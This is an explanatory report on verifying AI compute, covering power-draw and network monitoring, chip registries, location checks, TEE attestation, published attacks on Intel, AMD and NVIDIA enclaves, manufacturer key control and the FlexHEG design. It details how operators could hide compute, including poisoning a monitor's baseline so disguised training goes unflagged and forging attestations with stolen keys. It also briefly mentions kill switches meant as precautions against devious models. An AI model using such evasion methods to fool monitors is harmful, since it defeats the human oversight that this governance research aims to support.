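The test would still miss a hidden job that fits in the remaining memory, and it does not show what the processor is calculating. The challenge also runs on hardware that the operator controls. GPU attestation could help by showing that the answer came from the chip under test and not from a faster one elsewhere.

### What a power meter can rule out

A verifier who does not trust the chip can put sensors around it. Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable sets some limit on hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how strict that limit is. They divide the energy a chip uses into three parts:

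energy = (declared operations × energy for each) + (hidden operations × energy for each) + overhead

The meter shows only total energy use, and the energy per operation varies. On an NVIDIA A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. If an operator runs the declared work on data that uses little energy, while the verifier has to allow for data that uses a lot, the operator can divert up to 1.09 picojoules per declared operation to hidden work. That is enough for about two hidden 8-bit operations, which can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

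The hidden operations also have to fit into the time the chip has left. Under both constraints, the most work that could be hidden was 1.16 times the chip's entire capacity for 16-bit operations. This can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast. That figure is a theoretical ceiling. In a real attack, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as a run with no hidden work.

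The ceiling on hidden work falls to 34% if the verifier reruns the declared work to measure its energy use and also knows the chip's clock speed. It falls to 5.9% if the hidden work must also resemble real language-model calculations and the verifier can narrow down the overhead. No method of reading the clock speed from outside is ready for use. Even a 5.9% margin would be too wide for MIRI's limit, since that share of a 10,000-chip fleet could reach 10^24 operations in about 20 days. This fleet estimate is only a rough comparison, because Kimpson and colleagues tested individual chips and have not worked out the equivalent figure for a whole data centre.

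The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work from five-second recordings of one H200's power draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried an approach that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything that differs.

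In a test on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method depends on a clean initial recording. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all the training in one of the disguised runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the initial recording closely. The test model was also small (168 million parameters), and the simulated operator did not adapt to the detector.

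This kind of monitoring needs a sensor on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in power readings from a whole facility's meter. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the detector, so an alarm would be a reason to investigate but not proof of training. Power readings reveal when a company's computers are working and roughly what kind of work they are doing, but not the company's data or models.

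### Watching what leaves the data centre

Hidden training is of little use to a company that cannot get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all data passing through the cables between a cluster and the outside world. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which would be checked in a facility like the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues proposed. Most legitimate traffic would remain secret, because the auditor would hold only its hash.

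The design uses passive splitters that copy the light in an optical fibre, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The devices also have to remove messages that an operator might hide in packet timing or headers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design would cover only cables fitted with a device, so guards would still have to stop people from carrying out disk drives.

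The taps that Baker and colleagues proposed for the links between chips could reveal an undeclared training run in progress, but they would capture far more of a company's secrets.

### Chips that nobody declared

All these methods apply to data centres that the verifier knows about. To find others, the verifier can start with a registry, which gives each AI chip an identity and tracks it from manufacture to destruction. Ansari rates registries "near-term", partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. A key fused into the chip, like those used for attestation, makes its identity hard to copy. Registries reveal which chips a company owns, which Baker and colleagues consider much less sensitive than how it uses them.

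A registry that starts now would miss chips already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, but roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

Owners can also move chips after registering them. A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, the response time sets a maximum distance:

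distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) located one rented GPU to within 44 kilometres and another to within 270, with the accuracy depending on how close the nearest servers were. An operator cannot speed up a reply, so a fast one is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little because the operator may have delayed it.

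The verifier also has to know that the reply came from the right chip and not from another machine near the server. An attestation key can establish this. Ansari rates delay-based location checks "near-term" and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that manufacturers would have to update the chips' firmware. A location check does not show what the chip is computing.

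Chips that do not report their activity have to be found physically. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts (enough for about 10,000 H100s) by their large cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to find, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, because the cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

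In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) is more optimistic about finding small sites. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s without registering it. With cooling, a cluster of 16 draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power when they are closed. The 32 chips that could break MIRI's limit in a year would draw roughly 50 kilowatts. In one sample of 796 buildings with an average load above that level, only 6 had such steady demand. A national model of 492,000 such buildings had fewer than ten. Even at the sample's higher rate, inspectors would have about 3,700 buildings to visit nationally, which is manageable.

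Electricity companies have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the amount it billed for, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A cluster behind a large factory's electricity meter is much harder to spot. Inspectors would have to visit a sample of possible hosts. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take about 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out. The method does not cover sites that generate their own power. It also requires detailed electricity records from many businesses that have nothing to do with AI, which raises privacy and legal problems. It suits a government searching its own territory. A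 treaty partner would need access to a rival's grid data, and without it would have to rely more on satellites and intelligence.

Physical inspection can settle many of the questions that the other methods raise. For example, inspectors can look for hidden power cables or generators that bypass the meters. Koopmanschap and Barten would go further and move all AI chips into monitored facilities. If the monitoring there left too much doubt, inspectors could have the power cut and check that it stayed off.

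### Combining the methods

Several of these remedies build on a TPM or TEE, while others let the verifier manage without one.

| Remedy | Readiness | Role of a TPM or TEE | What it reveals about legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from every chip | Hardware on sale for newer chips, but no complete accounting system | Essential | Hashes and declared totals |
| Recomputation | Methods exist, but need machines both sides trust | A TEE can do the rerunning | Model, data and code, to those machines |
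| On-chip counters | Need research | Signs the readings | Amount of work, or much more if detailed |
| Memory challenges | Research | Ties the answer to the chip | Very little |
| Power sensors | Tested mainly on single GPUs | Not needed | Timing and type of work |
| Network taps | Designed | Not needed | Hashes, and any data the auditor selects |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Chip keys prevent copied identities | Who owns which chips |
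| Location checks | Near-term | Signs the chip's answer | Where the chips are |
| Inspection | Usable now | Not needed | Whatever the inspectors see |

An operator who wants to get past several of these checks has to keep its false records consistent across all of them. To hide a training run behind false inference records, for example, the operator would need inference jobs that passed recomputation, used the right amount of power and matched the network traffic leaving the building. Gloria Z thinks combining checks in this way might work, but lists completeness among the problems that have "no settled design".

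The 2026 experiments with power readings and location checks each tested one kind of evidence, so they do not show how well a combination would perform. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that the field still needed pilot programmes, but they cited one by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that used confidential computing to run safety evaluations. It tested whether an outsider could evaluate a model without seeing its secrets, and did not try to account for Anthropic's other computation.

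## Trusting the chip when its owner is the party being checked

Attestation from every chip, signed counters and location checks all depend on signatures from chips that the party being checked owns and houses. Chip makers developed these features for a different situation, in which a bank, for example, rents a server and wants to keep its data from the cloud provider's administrators and from other customers on the same machine. The bank has no reason to falsify evidence about its own software, and the provider has commercial reasons to keep strangers away from its hardware.

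When a regulator checks an AI company, the company chooses the software, may own the hardware and may gain from false evidence. Under a treaty, the party being checked could be a state, with laboratories for studying chips and legal power over the firms that make them.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as a way to separate who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. An AI company that trains its own model in its own data centre both runs the chip and controls the data. If it also designs the chip, as Google does, it fills all three roles.

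### What the manufacturers promise

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes an AI developer whose encrypted model runs on another company's machines. Confidential computing should stop that company's administrators from reading the virtual machine's memory, copying the unencrypted model from a disk or attaching ordinary debugging tools. NVIDIA's list of what it does not stop includes side-channel attacks, physical attacks, malicious or faulty code inside the virtual machine, and a corrupt administrator of the service that checks attestations or releases keys. The operator can also switch the machine off.

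Under NVIDIA's scheme, the model's provider defines the approved software. When a regulator checks an AI company, that provider is the company itself, so the regulator would have to review the software and keep its own reference values.

AMD's scheme makes similar assumptions. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, a customer has to trust AMD, the code in the virtual machine and whoever houses the running hardware. In a cloud, the company that houses the hardware usually runs the hypervisor too, so the customer trusts that company not to tamper with the hardware but assumes it might attack through the hypervisor. This is defensible for a rented server, because a rogue administrator can misuse a password more easily than tamper with a guarded machine.

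According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this division of labour arose because chip makers chose very low overhead over resistance to physical attack, which left cloud providers to guard the hardware. Researchers who build on these chips also assume that the provider guards the hardware, as Chantasantitam and colleagues did with PAL\*M.

A regulator and a cloud customer also worry about different failures. Any data leak harms the customer. It matters little to a regulator if an AI company can read its own model inside a TEE, but it matters a great deal if the company can forge an attestation. Leaks still matter to the regulator when they expose a signing key or an auditor's hidden test questions.

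| Threat | Manufacturers' position | Domestic regulator | Treaty partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator who controls the host's software | Covered | Needs this protection | Needs this protection |
| Malicious or faulty code in the protected area | Not covered | Has to review the code | Has to review the code, possibly without seeing state secrets |
| Side channels | Largely excluded | Matters if keys or secret tests could leak | The same, with a more capable attacker |
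| Physical attack by the owner | Not covered | Can add seals, visits and fines | Needs protection or lasting traces, even against state laboratories |
| False evidence from the manufacturer | Customer has to trust the manufacturer | Tolerable if the manufacturer is independent of the company | Unacceptable if the manufacturer answers to the other state |
| Operator switches the machine off | Not covered | Can treat missing evidence as a breach | Needs agreed rules on missing evidence |

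In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rates TEE attestation a "strong fit" for domestic regulation but only "applicable with caveats" for a treaty. Commercial demand may not remove those caveats. Gloria Z points out that AI companies want to assure customers that no dishonest operator can read their data, but gain little by also defending against a state that can enter the data centre and pressure the chip maker.

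### Broken guarantees and the manufacturers' replies

Researchers have repeatedly broken the guarantees of hardware already in use. In 2025 a team led by KU Leuven defeated Intel's and AMD's protections with limited physical access and equipment costing less than 50 euros. That October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that compromised newer Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that it also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on those processors.

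*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) covered another physical attack on both companies' TEEs. In November 2026, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) described two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, one of which let a dishonest host forge attestation reports. Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities the same month, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable (Kovacs, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, 2026).

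TPMs have flaws too. According to a security notice from the server maker MiTAC Computing, AMD believes its firmware TPM has a vulnerability that the Trusted Computing Group reported.

Intel responded to the October 2025 finding in *TEE.fail* (2025), where it maintained that such physical attacks are outside its threat model. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave a similar answer to researchers from KU Leuven and other universities.

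AMD has sometimes gone further than its threat model requires. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that might let someone with physical access run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD considered the flaw out of scope but supplied fixes anyway, releasing the first nine months before the notice. For a separate flaw in how its processors check updates to their internal code, AMD issued a fix that customers can confirm from the attestation report. AMD's *SNPeek* classed a set of side channels as known and out of scope, but pointed to new protective features in its Zen 5 processors.

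A fix is most useful to a regulator when it appears in the attestation report, because the regulator can then reject any machine without it. If the manufacturer plans no fix, the regulator has to protect the building that houses the machines or stop accepting that type of chip.

NVIDIA's design is harder for outsiders to assess. Researchers studying it for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) could read the source code of only one component, the module that connects the GPU to the operating system. They tested the rest where they could and otherwise made informed guesses about how it works.

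### Who controls the manufacturer's keys

Even an unbreakable chip doesn't protect against someone who controls its key or the keys used to certify it. The manufacturer keeps a root key and uses it, usually through intermediate keys, to certify the key in each chip. A verifier accepts any report whose signature traces back to that root key. Gloria Z points out that someone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could produce valid reports of any measurements without having the chip.

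In the earlier example with a simplified hash function, a clean start-up ends with 484 in the register and an altered boot loader gives 515. Someone who could certify keys could sign a report of 484 for the altered server, and the signature, certificates, fresh random number and reference values would all pass the checks.

This could happen even if the manufacturer is honest. A thief or a bribed employee could misuse its keys, and a government could order the manufacturer to misuse them in secret. Whether a verifier can accept that risk depends largely on which government has authority over the manufacturer.

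Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. A US regulator checking a US AI company might reasonably rely on them, since they are subject to US law and separate from the company being inspected. A Chinese inspector checking the same data centre under a treaty would have to consider that the US government might order them to falsify reports.

American inspectors checking NVIDIA chips in China would have less to fear from the manufacturer, but China would worry that the US could fabricate evidence of a violation. A forged report would look exactly like a genuine one. If each country used its own chips, each would have to rely on signatures that the other could forge. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on manufacturers based in one party's country.

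### Revocation

When someone steals a chip's key, the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate so that verifiers stop accepting it. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI on confidential processors and GPUs, relies on NVIDIA for this step too, because the verifier has to check an NVIDIA service to see whether the company has revoked any of the GPU's certificates.

Whoever can revoke a chip's certificate can make the chip fail verification even if nobody has tampered with it. A government that could direct the manufacturer could order it to revoke the certificates of a rival's chips and then accuse the rival of failing to provide evidence. The treaty parties could keep a joint revocation list instead, but they would have to agree on what counts as proof of theft.

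Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the theft and reporting it. An operator that extracted the key from its own chip has little reason to report it, unlike a cloud provider whose chip key leaked.

Verifiers may also hesitate to reject chips with a known flaw, because a flaw often affects a whole product line. If a cluster has 10,000 affected chips, revoking them all would stop an honest owner from proving anything about the cluster, while leaving them valid would let a dishonest owner keep using forged reports.

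### Replacing a signature algorithm

Someone could also forge signatures by breaking the mathematics behind them. Most attestation today uses RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could break both. Post-quantum algorithms rely on mathematical problems that researchers expect to be hard even for such a computer.

A website can change its signature algorithm with a software update, but an obsolete algorithm in a security chip can mean replacing the hardware. The manufacturer fuses the chip's first key into the hardware and puts its first code in read-only memory so that no attacker can change them, which also prevents the manufacturer from changing them.

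New firmware might add a post-quantum attestation key, but the old key would normally have to certify it. Someone who could forge the old key's signature could certify a new key of their own. Inspectors could avoid this by visiting the data centre and recording each chip's new key while the old key was still secure.

Version 185 of the TPM specification added ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm, but TPMs already in servers generally follow earlier versions. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, which is a burden for a chip with little memory. NVIDIA's H100 signs its attestation reports with elliptic curves, as do the Intel and AMD processors that work with it. A server with a post-quantum TPM would therefore still depend on elliptic-curve signatures for evidence about its GPUs and TEEs.

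Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The statement names no algorithms, so it is not evidence that any particular attestation scheme is weak or sound.

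Old certificates need protection too. If someone learns to forge a signature in 2035, an AI company could produce a false training certificate dated 2026. A verifier can guard against this by storing the hash of each certificate on the day it arrives. A certificate that turns up later without a matching hash would be suspect.

### Open designs and independent keys

One proposed fix is to publish the security chip's design so that rival parties can examine it. OpenTitan is an open design for a separate root-of-trust chip, and Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into larger processors. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks, and expects shared security hardware to become like cryptographic algorithms and the Linux kernel, which people who distrust one another can all inspect.

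An open design would let Chinese and American engineers look for the same flaws, but it wouldn't show them whether a factory had built the chip to that design. Gloria Z acknowledges that fabrication and supply chains remain opaque. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the most serious threat from a state, because one hidden change could affect an entire production run. The parties could compare randomly chosen finished chips with the published design, but this destroys the samples and requires laboratories that both sides trust.

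Publishing the design also leaves open who certifies the keys. Gloria Z suggests involving several parties, so that no single one can forge evidence. For example, a chip could hold one key certified by an American authority and another certified by a Chinese one, and a verifier would accept a report only if both keys had signed it. Neither government could then forge a report by misusing its own certifying authority. But both keys would be in the same chip, so an owner who broke into it might get both.

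A chip could also derive its key from tiny, uncontrollable variations in its own silicon, using a technique called a physically unclonable function. The manufacturer would then not need to generate the key or keep a copy. Somebody would still have to record which public key belonged to which chip, and joint inspectors could do that when the chip left the factory. Ansari reports that the technique needs more research before a chip registry could depend on it.

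### The FlexHEG processor

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed a more thorough redesign, which they call FlexHEG. It is meant to hold even against a state that owns the chip:

1. The manufacturer puts the AI chip, its memory and a separate secure processor in one tamper-proof enclosure.
2. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the secure processor, which can sign, encrypt or block it.
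3. Firmware on the secure processor applies agreed rules, such as a limit on the total operations in a training run.
4. The secure processor accepts new firmware only if a set number of authorised parties have signed it.
5. If sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets and permanently disables the AI chip.

The hardware and firmware designs would be public, and the chip would not contact anyone without its owner's permission. The owner could compile the firmware themselves and run the chip with no outside network connection.

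The number of signatures an update needs determines who can impose or block it. If there are five parties and an update needs three signatures, any three parties can impose a rule on the other two. Requiring all five signatures prevents this, but it also lets a single party block an urgent security fix.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. To keep anyone from using the updates to force ever stricter rules on owners, each chip could always return to a permanently approved minimum set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together.

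The team was confident that some version was feasible, but unsure how secure it could be without making the chips much more expensive or slower. They were building a demonstration unit from standard parts for under $5,000, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Ansari reported that, as of April 2026, nobody had fabricated the full design or tested it against physical attack. There was also no published estimate of how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip down.

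The ability to disable chips has drawn more opposition than the ability to attest. NVIDIA argues that its GPUs should never have kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them. Requiring several governments to sign each update partly addresses this risk, because no government could issue a malicious one alone. But a flaw in the shared firmware could expose every chip that used it. Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers came to think fully automatic enforcement on the chip would probably not be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

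A version that did nothing but sign records would avoid part of this dispute, but its owner would still have to accept a device that destroys an expensive chip when it detects tampering. If each chip cost $30,000 and false alarms destroyed one in 1,000 each year, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose $300,000 a year. The owner might prefer a seal that records the intrusion and leaves the chip working.

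### Whether tamper evidence is enough

A tamper-evident chip must leave traces that inspectors can find if its owner tampers with it, but it does not have to keep the owner out. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for AI hardware and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, which aim to detect cheating rather than make it impossible.

Ansari's argument depends on dividing attackers into three groups. Commercial companies would mostly look for software weaknesses, which signed firmware and secure boot can address. Well-funded private groups could physically attack some chips, so protection has to make cheating cost more than compliance. States could defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing so thousands of times would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors might find traces of the tampering.

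KU Leuven's result weakens the first part of this argument. If equipment costing less than 50 euros can defeat a server's protection, any company with its own data centre could afford a physical attack. The researchers needed access only to the motherboard, so a seal on the processor package might not reveal such an attack. The seal would also have to cover the memory and other components, as FlexHEG's enclosure does.

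Seals are still useful to a domestic regulator, which can visit without notice, fine the company and protect employees who report tampering. Even if the attack was cheap, a company would have to weigh those risks against what it gained from false evidence.

Against a state, the value of tamper evidence depends on how many chips the state has to alter. Suppose inspectors choose chips at random from a fleet and always recognise an altered one. If 1,000 chips out of 10,000 have been altered, checking 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one:

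1 − (1 − 1,000/10,000)^30 ≈ 0.96

But 32 chips are enough to reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations in a year. If the state alters only that many, checking 300 of the 10,000 chips gives a 62% chance of finding at least one of them. In a fleet of a million, checking 300 gives a chance of about 1%.

The calculation also assumes that each altered chip can be used to produce false reports only about its own work. If the verifier accepts evidence from any genuine chip, someone with one stolen key could sign reports for many machines. The verifier therefore needs to tie each report to a particular machine. SC Media reports that none of the seven attested TLS methods Sardar's team tested prevented diversion to another machine.

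Tampering could also be discovered too late. If a state altered all 10,000 chips, inspectors would almost certainly find out at their next visit, but the fleet could complete 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, so the model would already exist by then. The likelihood of being caught may deter a state that expects a serious response, but it would not satisfy a treaty partner who believes that one forbidden model could give its rival a decisive advantage.

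Gloria Z takes physical attacks by states more seriously than Ansari does, and says a treaty violator could fairly easily extract keys from today's hardware. Gloria Z thinks years of testing and more open designs could fix most of the security flaws, but that trust in the manufacturer's keys is a harder problem. Seals do not help with that, because someone who controls those keys can forge a report without touching a chip.

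## What AI companies use this hardware for, and what holds them back

An AI company could use TPMs and TEEs to protect its models' weights from theft, to assure customers that their data stays private, or to prove to outsiders how it develops its models. Companies are investing in the hardware to prevent theft, and several already sell or run services that use it to keep data private. Efforts to use it to prove claims to outsiders are mainly pilots and prototypes, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let human evaluators into their offices instead.

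### The public record

*Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (OpenAI, May 2024) called for six security measures, starting with trusted computing for AI chips. OpenAI was worried about theft of model weights. A company can keep some secrets offline, such as the root keys behind website certificates, but it has to load weights onto connected machines to serve users or continue training. OpenAI therefore wanted the weights to stay encrypted until they reached the GPU. If each GPU had its own cryptographic identity, only authorised parties' chips could decrypt the weights, and a user's request could stay encrypted until it reached the chips that would answer it. Ordinary processors had long offered such protection through TPMs and TEEs, but OpenAI described the GPU versions as "still nascent".

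OpenAI also called for audits of infrastructure providers, so that AI developers could be sure their intellectual property was safe with those providers. It did not propose that outsiders use the hardware to check OpenAI.

A month later, OpenAI described the security of its training supercomputers in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). The main components listed in Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* are conventional ones, such as identity checks, access controls and key management on Microsoft's cloud.

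OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a Trusted Computing and Cryptography team whose work extends "from boot measurements to GPU confidential computation". The architect would deploy systems that use TPMs, secure boot and the TEEs of Intel, AMD and Amazon, and would help design secure chips, for a salary of $293,000 to $490,000. OpenAI is evidently spending money on this technology, but the advertisement doesn't show that any of it protects a training run today. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that OpenAI's head of hardware has also asked for secure execution in processors and AI chips, along with kill switches and sensors for abnormal behaviour, as precautions against the models themselves.

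Anthropic said its 2025 work on confidential inference was meant to protect weights from capable attackers and to prove that users' data stays private. It also considered limiting how fast data could leave any server that holds unencrypted weights, so that stealing them would take longer.

Google DeepMind's May 2024 safety framework included confidential computing on Google's own AI chips at its highest level of security, according to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. At an October 2025 workshop, however, a Google representative confirmed that those chips did not yet support it. Meta's WhatsApp service shows that the company can serve a model to the public from attested servers, but not that it can train one on them.

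OpenAI did not disclose in its six measures or its job advertisement whether its training clusters run in confidential mode, nor did Anthropic in its 2025 outline. Companies have good reason to keep their defences private, so their silence is not evidence that they don't use the hardware.

### Who pays for each use

| Use | Who pays | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | The AI company itself | OpenAI's hiring and Anthropic's design work |
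| Assuring customers | Businesses that buy private AI services, or companies such as Apple and Meta that want to attract users | Services on sale or in use |
| Proving claims to outsiders | No publicly known customer | Pilots and research prototypes |

A company that has spent heavily on training a model has good reason to pay to protect it. A May 2024 RAND report on model weights, which elsiejang1 summarises, defined five levels of security and recommended one of the top two for leading models. The fourth level requires that the key that decrypts the weights never leave the TEE, that the TEE withstand physical attack, and that it run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. RAND noted that NVIDIA's H100 did not meet the requirement on physical attack.

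A company that met this standard would already have much of what an outside verifier needs to check a served model, including a fixed program, an audit of it and a signed measurement. But to prevent theft, the company only has to show that measurement to its own key server. Sharing the evidence with a regulator would be a separate decision that has its own drawbacks and does not affect theft.

Customers' demand for privacy has produced the most finished products, such as Cohere's Model Vault and the confidential GPU machines on Google Cloud. elsiejang1 reports that NVIDIA began researching confidential GPUs because one customer asked, and that Google's representative thought more demand might bring the feature to Google's chips. A single large buyer may therefore influence chip design more than many policy papers, but regulators and treaty partners have not been buyers so far.

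### What the industry survey measured

The most widely quoted figures on adoption come from a survey by the market researcher IDC, sponsored by the Confidential Computing Consortium, which promotes the technology. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports that IDC questioned 600 IT leaders in July 2025. They worked in 15 industries, for organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees, and all helped specify or develop systems for confidential or regulated data.

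Of these respondents, 18.3% said their organisation used confidential computing in production and 56.7% said it was piloting or testing it. Bues adds the two figures to say that 75% of organisations are "already using" it, although most of them were only piloting or testing it. A further 18.7% planned to deploy it within two years. Production use was highest in financial services, at 37%, followed by healthcare at 29% and government at 21%, according to the Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025).

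IDC also asked what challenges or risks respondents saw:

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Validating attestation chains of trust | 84.5% |
| Niche technology with few proven examples | 77.7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 74.7% |
| Inconsistent cloud providers, leading to lock-in | 68.2% |
| Lack of standardisation | 62.2% |
| Slower computing | 21.3% |
| Writing code for a particular architecture | 19.7% |

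Respondents named attestation as a difficulty more often than anything else, and it is also the difficulty that matters most to an outside verifier. But many of them were predicting it rather than reporting it from production. Only 18.3% had a production system, so at least 66% of all respondents must have named attestation without having one. The Linux Foundation calls the "niche technology" answer a misconception, but it may have been a fair description, since fewer than one in five organisations had the technology in production.

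IDC's survey is useful mainly as evidence that checking attestations is hard, even for organisations that want to do it and have no dispute with the party they are checking. It does not measure what AI laboratories do. Google and Meta are too large for its sample, and a bank that protects a database on ordinary processors has different problems from a company training a model on thousands of GPUs.

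### The cost of running it

Lost throughput is the best-documented drawback for an AI company. Well-tuned serving loses a few per cent, but training lost 10 to 32% in the 2026 tests on eight GPUs. IDC's respondents ranked slower computing well below most other problems, probably because few of them run anything as sensitive to delays between chips as a training cluster.

Engineers would also lose some of their tools. Anthropic lists disabled debugging among the features its trusted environment needs, and NVIDIA switches off a GPU's performance counters in confidential mode. A team trying to find out why a training run has slowed down would want both debugging and the counters. Any estimate of the engineering hours this would waste is a guess.

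Frequent code changes are harder to handle in training than in serving. Anthropic's loader design leaves fast-changing serving code outside the trusted part. In training, the fast-changing code includes what a verifier most wants to identify, such as the training method and the program that selects the data. As a hypothetical example, if a company started 200 experiments a day and each needed a 30-minute review, the reviews would take 100 hours a day, or more than 12 full-time reviewers. The company could attest only its largest runs, which use code that changes less often, but a verifier would then need another way to confirm that the unattested runs were small.

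Few leading companies could switch everything to confidential mode even if they accepted these costs, because they use several kinds of chip. Anthropic trains and serves its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. elsiejang1 compared the chips that American laboratories use and found from public documents that only NVIDIA's had confidential computing built in:

| Chips | Protection in public documents |
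|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs since Hopper | Built into the GPU, with attestation |
| AMD Instinct GPUs | A protected link to a confidential virtual machine, but no TEE on the GPU |
| Google's AI chips | Secure boot and a root of trust, but no memory encryption on the chip |
| Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation by the surrounding server, but no memory encryption on the chip |

NVIDIA's GPUs mostly protect their memory with access controls, not encryption, so the lack of encrypted memory counts less against Google's and Amazon's chips than this comparison suggests. Their lack of a TEE that can attest on the chip itself matters more. A company can keep its most valuable weights on NVIDIA hardware, but as elsiejang1 points out, this gets harder as the company uses more kinds of chips.

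OpenAI's hardware is becoming more varied too. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* names AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras as partners alongside NVIDIA. OpenAI also planned to deploy its own inference chip, Jalapeño, by the end of 2026. If it also controls the keys in that chip, OpenAI would be vouching for itself, as Google does.

Most of these machines belong to other companies. OpenAI rents computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, and Anthropic's loader design also depends on its cloud providers. An AI company that wants to give outsiders complete evidence would need each provider to share information about its servers. If one provider refused, the company could move the work or leave a gap in the evidence. In IDC's survey, 68% of respondents complained of inconsistent clouds and lock-in, which suggests that customers already find it difficult to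 move.

### Secrets, liability and going first

Hashes of a company's programs and data reveal nothing by themselves, but someone outside the company has to see the files behind them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish. This is good evidence that the company guards the relevant secrets, but it doesn't show that secrecy kept Anthropic from adopting attestation. A confidential reviewer could hold the reference values, and Anthropic already shows outside evaluators information that it won't publish.

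Precise evidence could also create legal risk. Suppose a company estimates that a training run used 9.8 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a signed meter later shows 1.02 × 10^25. Regulators would then have proof that the company had missed its obligations, which they might otherwise never have discovered, and anyone suing the company could use the same proof. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer to rely on the estimate. This is conjecture about AI companies' motives. IDC did not offer legal exposure as an answer in its survey, and only 0.2% of respondents chose "other challenge".

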